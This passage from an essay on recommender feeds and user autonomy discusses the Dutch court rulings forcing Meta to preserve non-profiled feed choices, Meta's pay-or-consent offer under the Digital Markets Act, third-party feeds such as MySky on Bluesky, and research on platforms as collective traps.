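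But the same regulations require providers to promote "mainstream values" and to show approved content prominently on home pages and trending lists. Someone who turns off personalisation may therefore see a page that reflects the state's priorities instead of their own past behaviour. In November 2024, Chinese regulators also began a campaign against addictive feeds and "information cocoons", in which people see only more of what they already like. A right to switch off profiling makes users more autonomous only if the replacement feed leaves them room to choose.

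### A choice that lasts

Facebook and Instagram users had a non-profiled option under the European law, but the apps returned them to the profiled feed whenever they started a new session or moved between sections. Bits of Freedom sued in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch general election, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that users choose the non-profiled feed deliberately and do not deliberately reverse that choice by moving to another part of the app. The court added that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

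The ruling resembles the view that a service shouldn't quietly assume from Ruth's behaviour that she has withdrawn her request, but it is narrower because it protects her choice of feed and not a click on "Not interested".

The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice when the user changes sections or closes the app, and to make the option easy to reach in several places where it wasn't. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, roughly three months after the ruling, although about 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

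The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March. Meta had stopped contesting the violation in that appeal, though it still disagreed with the finding and planned to dispute it in full proceedings. The penalty for not complying had been €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The appeal court doubled the maximum to €10 million because it thought €5 million gave a company of Meta's size too little reason to comply. In May, Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but not the facts. The case was still open when Fabbri wrote in late July.

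The orders cover only the Netherlands, though the law is the same throughout the EU. In an answer to parliament (Officiële Bekendmakingen), the Dutch government denied that the court had created a stricter national standard and noted that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law. The dispute is also spreading to other services. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, published a complaint under Articles 27 and 38 about YouTube's non-profiled option.

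Fabbri notes that the Commission had not yet officially interpreted what counts as an accessible choice. The Commission has been more active on design. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act through features that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported. If the finding becomes final, Meta could have to change the feed even for people who never change their settings.

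Bits of Freedom also complained that users who chose the non-profiled feed lost important functions of the app. The appeal court did not rule on this because the group had not attached a legal claim to it, so the judges never decided how much worse an alternative can be before it stops counting as one.

### Options that cost money or quality

Meta has faced that question in a dispute about advertising. Under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, the largest technology companies need a user's consent to combine personal data from different sources for advertisements. They must offer users who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In November 2023, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between accepting fully personalised advertisements and paying €9.99 a month on the web for a version without advertisements.

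Meta defended the subscription by saying it followed "the direction of the highest court in Europe" (Fortune, 2024). This argument had serious support, because in 2023 the Court of Justice had described an equivalent alternative for people who refuse consent, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But in April 2025 the Commission found that the offer broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Meta's commitments to give EU users a choice*. The finding covers March to November 2024 because Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements that November (IRIS Merlin, 2025).

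Users who chose the new version could have their browsing interrupted by ad breaks, and many probably never reached the choice because an earlier screen told them they were "all set". Meta agreed to revise the offer again, and the European Commission (2025) welcomed this as giving users an "effective choice" between sharing all their data and sharing less. Users saw the revised version in January 2026.

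The European consumer organisation BEUC was less impressed. In *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), it acknowledges that the misleading screen has gone but objects to much of what remains. Meta still asks users first whether they want to pay, and tells only those who decline about the less personalised version. Meta also describes that version less favourably and still interrupts people who choose it. BEUC has an interest in the dispute because it has filed complaints against Meta since 2023, but readers can check most of these points on the screens it reproduces.

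An option can be genuine even if it has a price or a drawback. People pay for newspapers, and a chronological feed will always miss good posts by strangers. A more useful test is whether the disadvantage follows from the choice itself or the company has added it. Meta's advertisements will inevitably be less relevant if it uses less personal data. But the ad breaks are a disadvantage Meta has added, because, as BEUC argues, having less data doesn't make it necessary to interrupt people.

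Meta could answer that less relevant advertisements earn less money, and that it has to recover the loss somehow. In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for being willing to ignore the economic harm that enforcement does to companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user brings in €6 a month with full personalisation and €4 with less. Ad breaks that earned €2 a month would recover the loss, but if they earned €5, Meta would be punishing the user for refusing.

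Even the €2 is fair only if Meta was entitled to the €6. If users sell their personal data in exchange for the service, it is reasonable to charge those who sell less of it. If people have a right to refuse, charging them for refusing is like charging voters for a secret ballot. The Digital Markets Act is closer to the second view, since it forbids companies from making a service conditional on consent or degrading it for people who refuse.

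A fee also affects people differently. Ruth could probably afford €10 a month, but a teenager without a bank card couldn't pay it. Even for Ruth, the subscription wouldn't solve the problem, because it removes advertisements but not the political clips.

The same test applies to feeds. If Ruth chooses a feed that doesn't profile her, she should expect duller recommendations, but she should still be able to search for a friend or reply to a message, because neither depends on profiling.

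### Letting outsiders write the menu

All these rules leave the company to design the alternatives, often against its own interests. In 2020 a working group at Stanford University under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", software from other providers that would filter or rank a platform's posts. Users would choose a provider, so neither the platform nor the government would control what everyone saw. In *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU* (2021), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 likewise asked the European Parliament to separate the hosting of posts from their selection. Articles 27 and 38 do not require this separation.

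Bluesky built something close to middleware without being legally required to. It now has thousands of third-party feeds, and a tool called Attie lets people create one by typing what they want, as *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* describes.

One of the most ambitious outside feeds is MySky, by the computer scientist Jonathan Stray and the researcher Renée DiResta. They introduced it to readers of the newsletter New_ Public in September 2026, in a post that the site credits to DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. More than 60,000 people use it each day. Its settings follow the stages of an ordinary recommender:

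- Sources: users decide how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and popular posts. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so raising one lowers the others.
- Ranking: users set how much weight goes to predicted engagement and how much to being "constructive", which covers reasoned argument, personal experience and respect across differences. There is also a slider for politics.
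- Diversification: penalties stop one author or topic from filling the feed.

Ranking sliders let users keep a subject in their feed while ranking provocative posts about it lower, which topic controls cannot do. Suppose a provocative post about a local election scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a calm explainer scores 0.6 and 0.7. With MySky's default of equal weights, the explainer leads by 0.65 to 0.50. If the two weights add up to one, the provocative post moves ahead only when engagement gets more than about 71 per cent. These scores are invented, but MySky users can change the weights. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and what determined its position. Christman's test requires this kind of explanation.

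Letting outsiders provide the options answers part of the complaint that the platform decides what users can choose from. Stray and DiResta have no advertisements to sell against Ruth's ninety minutes, and if she dislikes their options she can use another provider's. But they still decided that "constructive" should be a slider, what counts as constructive, and that the slider should start at half the weight. They are open about this and deny that any algorithm is free of values. A user who wants funny posts, or posts from people with few followers, needs another provider to offer that option.

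Providers also need money. Running MySky's full system costs thousands of dollars a month because it processes every new post as it appears. Simpler feeds can be very cheap. Willison (2026) describes a popular one that recommends posts that people with similar likes have enjoyed. It runs on a gaming computer in its maker's living room for $30 a month, and the maker thinks it could serve all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily users with a cheaper algorithm. Blacksky Algorithms, which builds community-owned social media on the same technology, relies on subscriptions and had raised $6,158 of its $7,500 monthly goal. Volunteers and subscribers may be enough to keep a few good feeds going. But if a feed became popular and its maker started selling advertisements to pay for it, the maker could have the same incentives that users had tried to get away from.

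Most platforms don't give outside providers any access. On 1 September 2026, Mike Masnick reported that X had shut down Nitter and Xcancel, two outside services for reading its posts (Masnick and Beadon, in *protocols*). Masnick sits on Bluesky's board and so has a stake in the comparison, but the shutdown illustrates that an outside option that depends on the platform's permission is no more secure than one of the platform's own settings. For middleware to strengthen users' position on X or Instagram, the law will probably have to require platforms to provide access, with rules about who may see private posts and what they may do with them.

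Choosing still takes work when outside providers supply the feeds. Wiggins, a Bluesky user who set out to build a personal feed, found that filters take too much effort to maintain as interests change, so most people will probably rely on a provider they trust.

### One person's feed affects other people

*Recommender Systems and Autonomy* (2021) argues that recommenders affect collective self-determination as well as the individual autonomy discussed so far. If Ruth filters out angry political content and her neighbour asks for more of it, both still live under the council they help to elect.

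The default also affects what people write. A local politician who wants attention will post whatever does well in the feed that most voters use. If that feed favours posts that get comments, the politician has a reason to be provocative, which leaves fewer calm posts for Ruth's calmer feed to show. MySky can reorder existing posts, but if nobody writes explainers because they don't spread in the default feed, it has none to show her.

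A better feed can also benefit people other than its user. Stray reports an experiment in which feeds that favoured constructive posts reduced hostility between political groups. If a user becomes less hostile to the other side, the people on that side benefit too. A user who considers only the benefit to herself may therefore choose such a feed less often than would be best for everyone.

This gives other people an interest in the default and in what the system rewards, but not a right to set Ruth's feed. Individual settings can't represent that interest. Duties like those in Articles 34 and 35 are better suited to it because they concern a platform's effect on public debate as a whole.

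### Staying on a service one wishes did not exist

Even perfect control over a feed wouldn't help people who would rather everyone left the platform. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth investigated this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper based on incentivised experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on, and then how students would value having everyone deactivate, themselves included.

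On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok alone and $47 to leave Instagram alone. But they would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. If the situation in which everyone leaves counts as zero, and the averages can simply be added, the results are:

| Situation for the average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays | −$28 | −$10 |
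| The user leaves and everyone else stays | −$87 | −$57 |

Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. A company or an economist who looked only at individual choices would miss this, and would conclude from the difference between the last two rows that TikTok was worth $59 to its users. Students without accounts, too, would have paid for others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

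College students may feel more pressure to be on these platforms than older people, and imagining a campus without TikTok is harder than putting a price on one's own account. The study also concerns whole platforms rather than their rankings, so better feeds might remove some of the loss. Still, the gap between leaving alone and leaving together is large, and a settings page does not close it.

On Raz's account, these students have an option to leave, but not the one most of them want. Only a group can provide that option, for example if a whole year at a school agrees to stay off an app until exams are over. Technology could also make it easier for one student to leave without the others. Berjon (2025) points out that unhappy Bluesky users can take their data and followers to another provider. If TikTok had to allow the same, a student could leave the app and still see what her friends posted.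 That would help if she stays because she is afraid of losing touch with them, but it would help less if she stays because everyone at lunch is talking about a video, since she would probably still feel she had to watch it.
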